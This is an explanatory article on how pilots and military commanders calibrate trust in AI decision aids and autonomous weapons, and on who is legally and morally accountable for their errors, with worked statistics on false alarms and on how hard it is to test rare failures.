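# Trust and accountability when pilots and military commanders rely on AI

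## What trust, reliance and accountability mean for an operator

Pilots and military commanders have worked with automation for decades. Autopilots hold course and altitude, warning systems alert crews to terrain, and air-defence computers sort radar contacts. Newer software uses artificial intelligence (AI) to identify objects in sensor data or to rank courses of action. The pilot or commander, as the system's operator, keeps authority over the result and has to answer for it, including the machine's part in it. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with equipment, ask whether operators rely on such machines too much or too little. Lawyers and philosophers ask who should answer when the machine is wrong.

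In an invented case, a radar contact approaches a warship and an identification system labels the aircraft hostile. An officer in the operations room has ten seconds to reject the label or accept it, which clears the ship to fire. Trust is the officer's expectation that the system will do its job, in a situation where the officer would suffer if it failed. Reliance is the behaviour of following the system, delegating to it or leaving it unchecked. An officer who doubts the system may still accept the label because ten seconds leave no time to check it, while one who trusts the system may reject the label after noticing that an airliner is due on that track. Trust is calibrated when it rises and falls with the system's actual reliability in the conditions at hand, so it might be high over open ocean and much lower beside a civil air route.

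### Lee and See's account of trust

The most widely used account of how trust relates to reliance is Lee and See's *Trust in automation*, a review published in *Human Factors* in 2004. They define trust as the attitude that an agent (a person or a machine) will help someone reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and that person has something to lose, and they treat reliance as behaviour. They place intention between the two, as in an older model from social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. Circumstances often prevent an operator who trusts a system from relying on it, for example when there is no time to engage it or when engaging it takes more effort than it saves. Workload and self-confidence also affect whether the operator relies on it. Lee and See conclude that trust guides reliance but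 does not determine it. They object to defining trust as a behaviour because doing so confuses the effects of trust with those of other factors, such as a heavy workload.

In their account, trust rests on information about the automation's performance, process and purpose. Performance is what the automation does, which for the officer means how often this system has labelled aircraft correctly. Process is how the automation works and whether its methods suit the situation. This is hard to convey for software that learned its classifications from data, because even its builders may be unable to state the rule it applies. Purpose is why the designers built it and whether the operator is using it as they intended. When a ship moves next to an airline route, the officer has somewhat less reason to trust a system designed for fleet combat in mid-ocean, however good its record. Trust that depends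 on a single basis tends to be volatile, because an officer who knows only that the system has always been right has little other reason to trust it after its first visible mistake.

Lee and See define overtrust as trust that exceeds what the automation can do, and distrust as trust that falls short of it. They add two properties that a single level of trust doesn't capture, resolution and specificity. Resolution is how finely trust distinguishes degrees of capability. It is poor if a system's accuracy drops from 95 to 60 percent and the officer's trust hardly changes. Specificity is how closely trust is tied to a particular function and moment. The officer may have good reason to trust the system's estimate of an aircraft's position but little reason to trust its guess at the pilot's intent, or good reason to trust both in clear conditions and neither under jamming. An officer whose trust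 matches the system's average performance can therefore still trust it too much or too little when a decision depends on it.

Mismatched trust leads to what Parasuraman and Riley in 1997 called misuse and disuse. Misuse is overreliance, seen in poor monitoring or biased decisions. Lee and See cite the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew failed to step in after an automated navigation system malfunctioned; the ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. Disuse is the neglect of automation that would have helped, as when operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers. Parasuraman and Riley trace much disuse to false alarms. Designers who set an alarm to miss almost nothing often fail to consider how rare the danger is, and when it is very rare, most of the alarms will be false. Parasuraman and Riley also describe automation abuse, in which designers and managers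 automate a function without considering how this affects the performance of the people who do the rest of the job. Such abuse can lead to misuse and disuse by operators.

### Following wrong advice and rejecting right advice

Automation bias means using a system's output instead of doing one's own checks, so that the system's errors become the operator's errors. This can cause a commission error, in which the operator acts on wrong advice, or an omission error, in which the operator fails to act because the system gave no warning. Algorithm aversion is the opposite problem, in which the operator rejects advice when following it would have been better.

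| | Officer follows the label | Officer rejects the label |
|---|---|---|
| **Label is right** | The ship defends itself: appropriate reliance | An attacker gets through: under-reliance, possibly from algorithm aversion |
| **Label is wrong** | The ship fires on a harmless aircraft: over-reliance, a commission error | The harmless aircraft flies on: appropriate rejection |

Omission errors fit into the table only if one counts silence as advice that nothing is there.

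A lecture on the dangers of automation bias might make the officer reject more labels. Some of those labels would be wrong and some right, so commission errors would fall while missed attackers rose. Both errors fall together only if the officer gets better at telling right labels from wrong ones. Signal detection theory, a standard tool of experimental psychology, gives each of these a number. Let H be the share of right advice that a person follows and F the share of wrong advice that the same person follows, and let z convert a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve. Then

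d′ = z(H) − z(F)  and  c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)].

The first number, d′, measures how well the person tells right advice from wrong. The second, c, measures the person's general tendency to accept or reject advice, whatever its quality. It is negative for someone who tends to accept advice and positive for someone who tends to reject it.

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) applied this to ten datasets of over 41,000 human decisions, on tasks from diagnosing skin cancer to spotting deepfakes. When people's own answer differed from the AI's, they adopted right advice in only 34 percent of cases and rejected wrong advice in 80 percent. Those averages imply a d′ of about 0.4 and a c of about 0.6, meaning that people were poor at telling right advice from wrong and markedly preferred their own opinion. The study compared this with an arrangement in which a person and the AI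 judge separately, and a second person who has not seen the AI's answer breaks any tie. This second arrangement was more accurate in all ten datasets. The tiebreakers sided with the AI in 71 percent of the disagreements where it was right, but went against it in only 47 percent of those where it was wrong. By a rough calculation, in every hundred cases rejected right answers fell from about 14 to 6, while accepted wrong answers rose from about 3 to 7. The more accurate arrangement could therefore easily be the worse one if accepting a wrong answer means shooting down an airliner.

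Overall accuracy can also hide a change in how much evidence people require. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) compared AI systems that recommend an answer with systems that help the user weigh hypotheses. Accuracy was similar, but the recommendations lowered the amount of evidence users required, even among experts in the subject. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) similarly defines over-reliance as requiring too little evidence for the stakes, and reflexive suspicion as requiring too much. The right threshold for a task depends on how common errors are and how much harm each kind does.

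### Measuring calibration

The easiest way to study trust is to ask people about it. Researchers have tested trust questionnaires with some care. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a review of measures, describes a three-item scale from 2025 whose scores responded to changes in a system's trustworthiness and predicted people's intention to rely on it. But the review warns that a high or low score does not by itself show good judgment. If an officer rates their trust in a system at nine out of ten, that trust is well calibrated only if the system deserves a nine, and the score does not show whether it does.

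A person's trust score also predicts little about what they will do. Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, reviewed the correlation across people between trusting automation and depending on it, and found it quite low on average. A US Army aeromedical laboratory study, *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025), found a similar result with 17 military aviators who worked on several simulated flight tasks at once. The type of task and the workload predicted how they used the automation, but their general propensity to trust technology and their stated trust after each trial did not. Seventeen people are too few to rule out a modest link, though the result agrees with the wider review. Trust and reliance can even run in opposite directions. Students in *Do We Know What They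 Know We Know?* (2026) trusted AI less than human experts but relied on it more, partly because of social barriers to approaching the experts. Lee and See cite an older experiment in which people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation caught 53.4 percent of the automation's failures, while low scorers caught 18.7 percent.

Watching behaviour is better, but simply counting how often operators agree with the system also misleads. If a system is right 95 times in 100, an operator who accepts all its advice will be 95 percent accurate but will catch none of the five errors. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies that tried to improve on this count. Ten of them asked participants to decide before seeing the advice, then measured how often they switched when they were wrong and the advice was right, and how often they kept their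 decision when they were right and the advice was wrong. Together, these two rates indicate whether people can tell good advice from bad. Cases where the person and the system agreed from the start are of little use, because the person may have ignored the advice.

This design has a drawback for studying operators because it gives participants an opinion to defend, whereas the officer sees the label first and may never form an independent view. Twenty of the 22 studies used this kind of sequential procedure, and 20 used lay people or crowd workers with little at stake.

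Other researchers compare trust directly with capability. In *CRIDIT*, Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026) subtract an estimate of the system's trustworthiness from an estimate of the user's trust, both on a scale from 0 to 1, and count the result as over-trust if it exceeds a set tolerance. They found a weakness when they ran the method in a chatbot. The estimate of trustworthiness started from a general benchmark rather than from evidence about the task in hand, so a user's trust could match the estimate even if the user was wrong about the system.

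*Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026) avoided this by comparing each participant's ratings with the AI's performance on the cases that participant had seen. The 418 British participants each judged 15 AI assessments of skin lesions. There was no evidence that calibration improved with experience over the 15 cases. Ratings of trust, trustworthiness and likely accuracy correlated at between 0.87 and 0.93, so people who are asked how much they trust an AI may in effect be estimating its accuracy.

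All of these methods require a known right answer. Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, argue that calibration suits well-defined problems and misleads where the goals and options are unsettled. The officer faces both kinds of problem. Whether the aircraft is hostile has a right answer, which a test range can supply, but the decision to fire, wait or issue a warning depends on aims and consequences that no test set contains. Even on whether an aircraft is hostile, service records are weaker evidence than test ranges, because an officer who rejects a hostile label and watches the aircraft turn away may never learn whether the label was right.

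### From advice to action without a human

Reliance takes different forms depending on what the system may do by itself. A decision-support system, like the one in the officer's case, recommends or ranks options and leaves the decision to a person. A second design would fire after ten seconds unless the officer vetoed it. A third would engage any contact that met preset criteria, with no human decision about the particular aircraft. Military writers often describe these three designs as having a human in, on and out of the loop, respectively, though many real systems offer several modes and crews switch between them.

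The change matters most when the operator is busy. If the officer looks away for ten seconds, the advisory system does nothing and the veto system fires. That lapse might lead to the loss of the ship with the advisory system, or of an airliner with the veto system. With the fully automatic mode, someone decides to rely on the system much earlier, when switching it on, and bases that decision on a forecast of the conditions it will meet.

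Ranes and colleagues distinguish between compliance (following a recommendation), delegation (handing over a task that one could do by hand), intervention (overriding the automation) and reliance (leaving the automation engaged). "Reliance" usually has a broader sense that also covers compliance and delegation.

### Four meanings of responsibility

Suppose the label was wrong, the officer accepted it and the ship shot down an airliner. Calling the officer responsible may mean that the officer's decision helped cause the deaths, along with the false label and the captain's choice of position. It may also refer to felt responsibility, which is how far the officer regards the deaths as his or her own doing. Psychologists also study the sense of agency, the more basic experience of causing and controlling an action and its effects. Accountability means having to explain the outcome to a superior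 or the public and bear the consequences. Legal liability depends on what a court can establish under a particular body of law.

Causing a harm, having to account for it and feeling responsible for it often fall on different people. A captain who was asleep when the ship opened fire did little to cause the shooting but must still account for the ship. An officer whom every inquiry clears may feel responsible for the rest of their life. Philosophers speak of a responsibility gap when a machine has contributed to a harm and it would be unfair to hold anyone responsible, perhaps because the officer could not have detected the error and the developers could not have foreseen it.

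Accepting accountability beforehand also differs from receiving blame afterwards. An officer who takes the watch with the system running agrees to answer for what it does, knowing at best how often it errs. In Lee and See's scheme, this willingness to be exposed is closer to an intention than to trust, and an officer may accept the exposure because the post requires it, without much confidence in the system. The people who assign blame already know that the label was false. They may blame someone who took a small and reasonable risk, or someone who never agreed to the system and was only the last person at the controls. A survey in which officers say they would answer for an AI system's actions is therefore poor evidence of how an inquiry would treat them, nor does an inquiry's verdict reliably show what they had been willing to accept.

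The law assigns some accountability in advance. The pilot in command has legal responsibility for a flight and final authority over it. Under the doctrine of command responsibility, commanders are liable for subordinates' crimes that they knew or should have known of and failed to prevent or punish.

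## Who is answerable in law when a pilot or commander uses AI

### The pilot in command

In the United States, 14 CFR 91.3 makes the pilot in command responsible for the operation of the aircraft and the final authority over it, with no exception for what an autopilot or other software did. In an emergency that needs immediate action, the pilot may break any of the general operating rules as far as the emergency requires, and has to report this in writing only if the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, asks. Internationally, Annex 2 to the Chicago Convention, issued by the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN agency that sets common standards for flying, makes the pilot in command responsible for following the rules of the air "whether manipulating the controls or not". The pilot in command therefore answers for a flight even when the co-pilot or the autopilot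 is flying.

A pilot who is responsible for a flight is not liable for everything that goes wrong on it. The National Transportation Safety Board, which hears pilots' appeals against FAA penalties, set out a narrow defence of reasonable reliance in *Administrator v. Fay and Takacs* (1992). The defence applies if the task was someone else's responsibility, the captain had no independent duty or ability to check it, and the captain had no reason to doubt the other person's work. The Board wrote this test for reliance on people. If the Board applied it to software, a pilot who could have checked the output against another instrument would probably fail, while a pilot with no other source of information might pass.

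Software can change what a pilot is allowed to do without changing who is legally responsible for it. A US pilot normally may not deviate from an air traffic controller's clearance without getting it amended. One exception is when the aircraft's collision-avoidance system issues a resolution advisory, which is an instruction to climb or descend. A pilot who deviates from the clearance to follow the advisory must tell the controller as soon as possible, and remains in command of the aircraft.

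All this assumes a pilot who can intervene. Eding Yi, in the World Economic Forum's *When machines can make mid-flight decisions, who gives AI the authority* (2026), imagines an air taxi with no pilot on board. A thunderstorm blocks its route over a city, its communications are failing and another aircraft enters the same corridor. Certifying the software would not settle whether the taxi, a remote operator or air traffic control may choose the next move, because a system may be able to make a decision that nobody has authorised it to make. Yi also warns that a person may be formally responsible without the time, information or technical means to control the outcome, a position that the anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls a "moral crumple zone". Yi proposes that regulators decide in advance which decisions the machine may take alone and which need human confirmation, and that accountability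 extend to designers, manufacturers, operators and regulators. No aviation authority has adopted that scheme as an international rule. For now, a pilot who engages an AI system accepts responsibility for the whole flight and gets the authority to overrule the system.

### The commander's military duty and criminal liability

A military commander has a similar duty to answer for everything the unit does. Under US Navy Regulations, a commanding officer's responsibility for the ship is absolute. Filler's *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* gives the example of a captain who is asleep in her cabin when her crew causes a negligent collision. The navy relieves her of command because she was supposed to have built a crew that could act responsibly without her. An officer can be held accountable in this way without having committed a crime or had a guilty state of mind. Superiors enforce this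 accountability with reprimands and removal from command, and with a court-martial if the officer was derelict.

Command responsibility, the criminal doctrine, is much narrower. Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, makes a commander liable only if

- forces under the commander's effective control committed a crime within the court's jurisdiction;
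- the commander knew of it or, in the circumstances at the time, should have known;
- the commander failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or repress the crime, or to refer it for investigation; and
- the crime resulted from the commander's failure to control those forces properly.

The United States and Russia are not parties to the statute. In 1946, however, the US Supreme Court let stand the Japanese general Tomoyuki Yamashita's conviction on similar grounds.

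The doctrine is hard to apply to machines because it requires a crime by a subordinate. Suppose the warship's identification system, running in a fully automatic mode, destroys an airliner. A machine has no intentions and cannot commit a crime, and if none of the crew meant to attack civilians, there may be no crime for which the captain could be held responsible under Article 28. A prosecutor could try to charge the captain directly for using the weapon, but Article 30 normally requires intent and knowledge, and a captain who honestly believed that the system would hit only attackers had neither. A commander who negligently supervised soldiers can therefore be convicted under the statute, while one who was equally negligent in supervising a machine may not be. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, however, accepted recklessness as enough for unlawful attacks on civilians, and a US court-martial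 can convict an officer of dereliction of duty through negligence.

Article 28 still applies if a subordinate uses an AI weapon to commit a crime and the commander lets it happen. The difficult case is a machine that keeps making the same mistake. In the Lieber Institute's *Responsible AI Symposium*, law professor Chris Jenks imagines a commander with one crewed aircraft and one AI-enabled aircraft. Each mistakes a school for an enemy command post and attacks it. The commander knows this but sends both out again, and both keep hitting the wrong buildings. Jenks would hold the commander criminally liable for either aircraft's attacks once further violations were foreseeable and the commander could have stepped in. For the AI aircraft, the commander's decision to send it back out seems a firmer basis for liability than Article 28, since the aircraft is not a subordinate who can break the law.

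Jenks also asks why the first attack should be treated differently when a machine made the mistake. People often escape criminal punishment for such errors. In October 2015 a US gunship crew mistook a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, for a building held by the Taliban and killed 42 people. The US military disciplined 16 of its personnel but brought no criminal charges, saying that nobody had meant to strike a hospital.

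### Directive 3000.09

The main US policy on autonomous weapons is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09 and first issued in 2012. Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that the current version covers both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons but does not apply to the Central Intelligence Agency. Once activated, an autonomous weapon can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. With a semi-autonomous weapon, an operator first selects the targets or groups of targets.

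The directive's best-known requirement is that the weapon be designed to allow commanders and operators "to exercise appropriate levels of human judgment ...". This does not require a person to approve each target. The United States told the UN talks in 2018 that the appropriate level varies with the weapon and the setting, and that people can exercise judgment by deciding how, where and why to use a weapon, without controlling it by hand.

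Anyone who authorises, directs or operates the weapon must do so with appropriate care and follow the law of war, the weapon's safety rules and the rules of engagement. The heads of the major US commands must keep its use consistent with its design, testing and certification and with its operators' training. The weapon must complete an engagement within the time and area the commander and operator intended. If it cannot, it must break off or seek further instructions. Its interface must show operators the weapon's status and give them clear ways to switch its functions on and off.

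Senior officials review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. Some weapons are exempt, including some operator-supervised systems that defend crewed ships and bases against sudden or massed attack, and the deputy secretary can waive the review for urgent military need. A commander may therefore receive a weapon that has had neither review, and owes the same care in using it as with one that has passed both.

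The directive is under revision. As of March 2026, it had last been updated in January 2023 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which ordered a new version within 90 days and a review every year after that. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that the directive previously had no fixed revision cycle. In late July, an article in Just Security still treated the update as pending and urged the department to use it to tighten definitions, because people routinely confuse semi-autonomous, operator-supervised and fully autonomous weapons. The deadline was 3 September, so some of the 2023 requirements may since have changed.

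A Council on Foreign Relations commentary by Nguyen and Horowitz describes the memorandum as placing accountability for AI in the military chain of command rather than with outside regulators. But the clause that names commanders holds them accountable only for obligations on free speech, ideological bias, surveillance and privacy. It does not cover who is answerable when a weapon hits the wrong target.

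### The UN talks at the end of 2026

Negotiators have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 parties and works by consensus. An expert group drafts the text, and the December 2025 version, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), has a section on accountability. Its central point is that humanitarian law binds states and individuals, so nobody can transfer responsibility to a machine. States must ensure individual accountability, partly by keeping these weapons under a responsible chain of human command. The draft is less firm about giving individuals what they need to do the job, since states only "should" provide understandable interfaces, instructions and training, and "should" reduce automation bias as much as possible.

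The same draft would prohibit the use of an autonomous weapon if nobody can anticipate and limit its effects in an attack as humanitarian law requires. A later draft kept this prohibition and added requirements for predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability, which the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) urged states to preserve. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) also called for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, and for a rule limiting all others to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. A civilian bus carrying troops is temporarily a lawful target, but it may be carrying civilians again by the time an autonomous weapon strikes it.

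The expert group's chair told a United Nations meeting that the group had adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. Agreement on the wording did not settle its legal force. Turkey's delegate said, in another United Nations transcript, that the references to human judgment and control created no new legal standard and did not require constant direct control of a weapon.

The convention's review conference ended on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty, because the United States, Russia and other military powers opposed one, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). Delegates instead gave the expert group two years, 2027 and 2028, to draw up an instrument, and put off deciding whether it would be binding. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument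 or were open to negotiating one. The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate. Commanders who use autonomous weapons are therefore still subject to the general law of armed conflict and their own country's rules, but not to any treaty written for these weapons.

### The responsibility-gap argument

A rule can name a responsible person even when it would be unfair to blame that person. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines would create cases where no one could fairly be held responsible for what the machine did.

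1. It is fair to blame people for a harm only if they had enough control over what caused it and knew, or could have known, enough about what it would do.
2. With an ordinary machine, somebody usually meets both conditions. The manufacturer answers if the machine departs from its specification. If it works as specified, the operator answers, having known what it would do.
3. A learning system acts on what it has drawn from data, sometimes after leaving the manufacturer. Its designers did not write the rules it follows, and its operators cannot read them.
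4. Some of the harms it causes will therefore be ones that neither designers nor operators could control or foresee.
5. The machine cannot bear the blame either, so no one can fairly bear it.

Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines or accept harms that its usual ideas of responsibility cannot deal with.

Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). He imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs a column of soldiers who have clearly signalled their surrender. The programmers may have warned the military that the system could attack the wrong targets, in which case those who chose to use it accepted the risk. The more autonomous the system is, the less its choices can be attributed to the people who built it. Sparrow compares them to parents, whom nobody blames for what their children do after leaving home. Armies would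 prefer to hold the commanding officer responsible, as they do when artillery shells miss. Sparrow thinks this becomes unfair once the weapon really chooses its own targets, because the officer's orders no longer determine whom it kills. The machine cannot be responsible either, because it cannot suffer and so cannot be punished. Sparrow adds a premise that Matthias did not need, that a war is fought justly only if someone can justly be held responsible for the deaths in it, and concludes that using such weapons is wrong.

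Both arguments are weakest in the move from the third step to the fourth, because an officer can know how often a system errs without being able to predict any particular error. Suppose tests show that a system labels one airliner in 1,000 as hostile, and that the ship will track 200 airliners during a deployment. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false label is about 18 percent. A captain who knows this and still lets the system fire automatically has taken a serious risk with other people's lives, and it seems fair to blame the captain for that. The same reasoning applies in the artillery case. It also applies to many present systems, which do not choose targets for reasons of their own in the way Sparrow imagined.

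The gap reopens if the error rate is unknown, perhaps because the ship has moved to waters unlike those in the tests or because the system has kept learning. Jenks describes a weapon that updates its library of targets from radar images while it circles. An enemy could trick it into learning the wrong targets. The UN draft would limit this danger by requiring human intervention before a system significantly changes its mission parameters. That requirement would not resolve the problem of opaque systems that stopped learning before delivery.

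### Holding the commander accountable for every weapon

Filler denies that AI itself creates a gap in responsibility. The commander answers for the forces, tactics and weapons that the unit uses, including AI weapons. Rifles and cruise missiles have no intentions either, and responsibility for using them has always rested with the people who authorise their use. If no one answers for an AI weapon, that is because an institution chose not to assign responsibility or neglected to do so. On this view, an audit trail helps because it gives investigators evidence about what the commander knew and did.

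This argument is convincing about accountability, since a navy can always decide to hold the captain accountable. But Matthias asked whether the captain deserves the blame, and a rule that assigns blame in advance does not settle that. The best defence of the rule is that officers know the terms when they accept command and its authority. That seems enough to justify removing a captain after a disaster she could not have prevented, since command is a position of trust that nobody has a right to keep, but it does not seem enough to justify sending her to prison.

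The rule can also fail in practice. Filler himself warns of a "moral car wash", in which senior leaders claim they lacked knowledge or control and their subordinates are held accountable instead. A commander who accepts the rule must be ready to lose their career over an error that no amount of care would have caught, and trust superiors to answer for their own part in it.

### A duty to foresee what the system will do

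If nobody can predict what a weapon will do, using it is itself a fault, and the person who authorised its use can fairly be blamed. This reply rejects the fourth step of the gap argument by placing the blame on an earlier decision. Filler holds that commanders must not use a system they cannot reliably understand in the current setting, however sophisticated it is, and that a simpler, more predictable one may be preferable. He gives the example of an algorithm trained in cities to flag certain behaviour as hostile, when the same behaviour in the countryside may be ordinary civilian life. The algorithm is working as designed, and the fault lies with whoever relied on its certification without considering the change of setting. The UN draft's prohibition on weapons with unforeseeable effects applies much the same idea to states.

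Deciding how much a commander must foresee is difficult. Armies deploy soldiers even though no soldier is fully predictable. Some unpredictability is even useful, Jenks points out in a Lieber Institute post, because an enemy finds a predictable force easier to counter. Jenks adds that engineers and officials build a tolerance for risk into the weapon before the commander receives it, and the commander might have chosen a different one. The advisers who proposed the Pentagon's AI principles assumed that a commander would have the information needed to make an informed choice, but Jenks doubts that this is realistic for everyone who might use such a weapon. Some systems also pass sensible tests and later fail in a way that nobody anticipated. The decision to use them was reasonable, so judging commanders by what they could foresee leaves no one to blame for the failure.

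Speed makes the decisions a commander takes beforehand more important. Jenks cites a 2020 US exercise in which AI helped cut the time between detecting a threat and launching a response from 20 minutes to 20 seconds. In 20 seconds a commander can do little more than apply limits set in advance, such as the area, the duration and the types of target, so most of the judgment has to go into setting them. Filler regards this as delegating the execution of a decision while keeping responsibility for it.

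The duty to foresee does not justify leaving the system off. Filler argues that a commander who refuses an AI system that would have reduced civilian harm bears some guilt for the harm that follows. On this view, commanders must learn a system's limits before using it and must refuse it if they cannot learn them, but they may still have to answer for the harm that results from refusing.

### Reasonableness, and liability for those who approve the weapon

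In *AI Enabled Weapons*, a short proposal for reforming command responsibility, Jenks and Roff think the duty to foresee is too heavy for the commander alone. To meet the "should have known" standard, a commander watches subordinates for signs of coming violations. They argue that no commander can do this with AI-enabled systems carrying out various tasks across a mission. They would ask instead whether the commander acted reasonably, as judged by other commanders with the same training. That training would have to cover how to operate a system and the conditions and levels of risk in which it may be used. Without it, officers would have no common standard for judging one another.

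They would also make the officials who review and approve weapons, rather than the commander, criminally liable if the violations were objectively foreseeable. Jenks credits the idea to another military lawyer, Geoff Corn. If testers should have known that a weapon might mistake a school for a command post, and failed to limit it or otherwise reduce the risk, they would face prosecution. This puts liability closer to the people who had the time and data to find the fault.

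The change of standard may be smaller than it looks, because under Article 28 a court must already consider what a commander should have known "owing to the circumstances at the time", and it could take the opacity of an AI system into account. Shared training would add a clearer benchmark. Criminal liability for procurement officials would be a larger change, and existing law gives it little support. Article 28 does not apply to an official who approves a weapon but does not command the unit that fires it, and a careless test is not an intentional attack on civilians. Legislators would probably have to create a new offence.

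Suing the manufacturer is also difficult in the United States. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), a case about a Marine helicopter co-pilot who drowned after a crash, the Supreme Court protected military contractors from many claims over design defects. The protection applies if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor disclosed the dangers it knew of. The government's approval can therefore protect the contractor even when no official faces a penalty for approving the design.

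Under this proposal, responsibility would also shift as people learn more. In Jenks's example, the testers might be responsible for the attack on the first school if they could have foreseen the mistake. By the second attack, the commander knows what the aircraft does and can no longer use its approval as an excuse. If nobody could reasonably have foreseen the first attack, nobody would be criminally liable for it. Jenks notes that the law treats unforeseeable human error the same way. A commander who uses a system on these terms accepts a duty to stay within the conditions covered by training and approval, and to stop using the system when it behaves in ways not covered in training. The commander must also accept that some deaths under his or her command may lead to no conviction.

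## Why errors that kill demand stronger evidence before an operator relies

An officer accountable for mistakes needs to know how likely the system's advice is to be right. How high that probability must be to justify following the advice depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do.

### A threshold for following advice

Suppose again that the warship's system has labelled an aircraft hostile. Let p be the chance that the label is right. Let B be the loss the officer avoids by following a right label, in this case the damage an attacker would have done, and let C be the harm from following a wrong one. Compared with rejecting the label, following it gains B with probability p and costs C with probability 1 − p. On average it is the better choice only if

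pB − (1 − p)C > 0, which rearranges to p > C/(B + C).

If B is 1 and C is 4, the label must be more than 80 percent likely to be right. If C is 99, it must be more than 99 percent likely. These values of B and C, and those below, are illustrative.

The threshold depends only on the ratio of C to B. If shooting down an airliner and letting an attacker through would kill equally many people, and every death counts the same, the threshold is 50 percent whether ten people are at risk or a thousand. Justifying a higher threshold requires a reason to give more weight to the wrongful shooting. One reason is that the sailors accepted the risk of attack when they enlisted, while the passengers accepted no such risk.

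Larger stakes make it more worthwhile to check. Suppose a radio call would settle whether the aircraft is hostile, but the delay would cause harm K. Without the call, following the label has an expected loss of (1 − p)C and rejecting it has an expected loss of pB. The call is worth making if K is smaller than both. With B at 1, C at 4 and p at 0.95, the officer should call if K is less than 0.2. If B and C are both 100 times larger, the threshold for following the label is still 80 percent, but the call is worth making if K is less than 20. Lethal errors therefore justify gathering more evidence even when both mistakes are equally bad. In combat, the delay may also do more harm, because an attacker gets closer while the officer checks.

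The risk to the officer's own career also changes the threshold. Suppose the officer counts punishment by superiors as 5 on the same scale. If superiors punish officers who follow a wrong label, C rises from 4 to 9 and the threshold rises to 90 percent. If they instead punish officers who reject a right label, B rises from 1 to 6 and the threshold falls to 40 percent.

| Whom superiors punish | B | C | Officer follows the label if p exceeds |
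|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1 | 4 | 0.8 |
| An officer who follows a wrong label | 1 | 9 | 0.9 |
| An officer who rejects a right label | 6 | 4 | 0.4 |
| An officer who makes either mistake | 6 | 9 | 0.6 |

Blame can therefore make an officer rely on a system too little or too much. In the second row, the officer rejects labels that are 85 percent likely to be right, even though following them would do less harm on average. In the third, the officer fires on labels that are more likely to be wrong than right. Heavy punishment for both mistakes pushes the threshold towards 50 percent, because the officer comes to care more about being wrong than about which mistake does more harm. Blame only changes c unless it leads the officer to look for more evidence, which can improve d′.

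### Why most alarms about a rare threat are false

The officer cannot take p directly from the system's advertised accuracy. Suppose a detector raises an alarm for 95 percent of hostile contacts (its sensitivity) and stays silent for 95 percent of harmless ones (its specificity). If 1 percent of contacts are hostile, 10,000 contacts would on average divide as follows.

| | Hostile | Harmless | Total |
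|---|---|---|---|
| **Alarm** | 95 | 495 | 590 |
| **No alarm** | 5 | 9,405 | 9,410 |

Only 95 of the 590 alarms, about 16 percent, are right. An officer who fired on every alarm would hit something harmless about five times in six. The detector is much more reliable when it raises no alarm, since only 5 of the 9,410 contacts it doesn't flag are hostile.

On a test range where half of the objects are hostile, 95 percent of the same detector's alarms would be right. An officer who learned to trust it there would trust it far too much beside a civil air route, where far fewer contacts are hostile. At least 17 percent of contacts would have to be hostile for its alarms to reach the 80 percent threshold. If only 1 percent were hostile, engineers would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 5 percent to about 0.24 percent to reach it. Officers who call for very high precision when surveyed therefore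 have good reason to.

If a second detector of the same quality also raised an alarm, and its errors were independent of the first's, the chance that the object was hostile would rise to 78 percent, still just short of the threshold. But two detectors that use the same radar track or were trained on similar data are likely to make the same mistakes. An airline timetable may be more useful to the officer than a second algorithm because it is a separate kind of evidence.

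### Failures too rare to find by testing

To show that the false-alarm rate is below 0.24 percent, a test would need about 1,250 harmless contacts without a false alarm. The same statistical rule applies to failures over time. If a system fails at a constant rate of λ per hour, the chance that it runs for n hours without failing is e^(−λn), which drops to 5 percent when λn is about 3. After n hours without a failure, testers can therefore be 95 percent confident that the rate is below 3/n.

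Certification guidance for large airliners sets a much harder target. A failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours. Showing this by testing alone would take three billion hours without such a failure, or 1,000 years for a fleet of 1,000 aircraft each flying 3,000 hours a year. A single failure would lengthen the test, and after a significant change to the software, the earlier hours might no longer count.

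Ricky Butler and George Finelli made this argument about software in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They also considered whether engineers could avoid the problem by running several separately written programs. Two programs that each fail in one hour out of 100,000 would both fail in the same hour only once in ten billion hours if their failures were independent. But programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult cases, and a test long enough to rule out shared failures would be as impractical as the test it was meant to replace.

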